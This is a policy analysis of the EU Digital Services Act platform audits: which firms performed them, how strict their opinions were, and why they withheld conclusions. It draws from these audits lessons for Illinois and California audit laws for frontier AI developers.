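Large accounting firms have already signed opinions in a field with new laws, vague duties and powerful clients. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia.

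The auditors were often critical. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds (KPMG audits some of these platforms itself):

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
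| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

A platform can evidently fail overall because of a few breaches, so the overall opinion is a poor guide to how well the platform did. Some reports are more precise. For example, the 2025 audit of Google Play (Google, 2025) uses the category "negative – except for" for partial compliance.

In both years, the figures for individual duties add up to 100 percent after excluding cases in which auditors reached no conclusion. If auditors declined to judge the hardest cases, the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

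In 2025, platforms most often failed in their duty to promptly tell people who reported content what the platform had decided and how to challenge the decision. About 43 percent of the audit reports were negative on this duty. An auditor can check compliance by comparing dates and messages, much as an Illinois auditor could check whether a test came before a release.

The duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health, are much more like the promises in a frontier AI framework. The accountants were less strict about these duties. Albert found that auditors in the first round mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked its risks to safeguards. Platforms must, for example, assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search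 recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but didn't say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on these duties. They followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body for accounting firms, which advised auditors in many cases not to reach a conclusion on a duty the European Commission was already investigating. The stated reason was that the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert infers that auditors also feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them.

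The stated reason has some merit, since missing evidence can change a conclusion, but an auditor can still give an opinion on the evidence it has and disclose the investigation. FTI reached conclusions about X during an investigation, and some were negative. For example, X claimed that a separate assessment of its data-related risks existed but never produced one for FTI.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and replaced FTI with BDO, a large accounting firm that belongs to the industry body. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The change is suspicious but doesn't prove that X was looking for a less critical auditor. Critical auditors also don't always lose the client. In the 2026 round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and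 Jahangir, 2026).

If the Illinois attorney general were investigating whether a developer had skipped its weapons tests, an accountant following the European approach would withhold an opinion on the developer's most important promise, which was to run those tests. Illinois requires a conclusion on substantial compliance, so the developer might have paid for an audit that didn't satisfy the law.

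### What made those opinions possible

The platforms had to buy an audit, which gave the firms a market. The EU also specified the kinds of conclusion auditors could reach. Its rules, reproduced by Eurlexa, define a positive opinion as a conclusion, with reasonable assurance, that the platform complied with a given duty. The platform supplies the benchmarks, and an auditor who doubts them can still give a positive opinion with comments.

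Separate conclusions on each duty also helped, because an auditor who couldn't judge one duty could still report on the rest. The firms could also use a familiar standard, as BDO's *2025 X DSA Audit Report* (2025) did with ISAE 3000. The report addressed its opinion to the platform, which may make it harder for outsiders to argue that BDO wrote the opinion for them, although the report is public.

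Illinois creates a market for audits but provides little else on this list. It could require developers to publish the schedule of measures suggested earlier and let auditors report on each promise separately. Developers would still choose their own benchmarks, as the platforms do, so auditors should have to say which ones are too easy.

European law may produce the first comparable opinion on a frontier developer's product. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that the European Commission gave ChatGPT that designation on 31 August 2026, which requires it to have a yearly outside audit. The first 19 services to be designated published their audit reports about 19 months later. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's would appear around March 2028.

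Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the DSA audit duty applies to ChatGPT's search function. So even a clean opinion wouldn't show that OpenAI had kept its promises about biological weapons or escaping AI agents.

### What Illinois and California might change

If a court gave Illinois's phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" its accounting meaning, large accounting firms would have little competition and could insist on clearer frameworks before accepting work. Under the ordinary meaning, they would compete with evaluators and certifiers. Neither reading would reduce the liability that worried Morgan.

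California makes entry easier for accountants by letting them rely largely on their own profession's rules. SB 813, the IVO law, may also help them. According to Mondaq, it requires the state to try to avoid duplicate work by accepting existing audits and assurance engagements that meet substantially similar requirements. Accounting firms already produce many of these, including SOC 2 reports, but someone would still have to compare that work with the new requirements.

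The California Board of Accountancy warned that the 2025 version of AB 1405, the state's auditor registry law, would probably create inconsistencies in who could perform audits and how, according to a California Legislature analysis. Some of that risk remains in the final law because it gives accountants special treatment.

### Should accountants or specialists lead?

The case for accountants is that they know how to collect evidence, they answer to a regulator that can discipline them, and they have enough other clients to survive losing one. The platform audits support part of this case. The firms produced long reports on a new law within a year, and reported that most of their clients had broken it.

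The case for specialists is that accountants may not recognise a bad safety test. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms had checked a rule on labelling influencers' advertising. All the platforms passed, even though the auditors seemed to interpret the rule differently and some had checked it more rigorously than others. If accountants disagree about what counts as labelling an advertisement, they are unlikely to agree on how demanding a test for bioweapons knowledge should be.

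Specialist auditors also have problems with consistency. According to KPMG, Wikipedia was the only service without a negative finding in 2024 but had the highest share of negative findings in 2025. Albert's account implies that Holistic AI audited it both times. The auditor gave broader conclusions than most, which exaggerates the change in KPMG's count, but a reader can't easily tell whether Wikipedia's compliance got worse or the auditor got stricter.

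The platform audits suggest that accountants readily report failures when a duty is clear, but fall back on checking paperwork when the duty requires a judgment about risk. Accountants should therefore lead on whether a developer kept its checkable promises, and specialists on whether its tests could detect the danger. If each signed a separate public report, a large firm could sign without vouching for the model, though the developer would have to pay for both reports.
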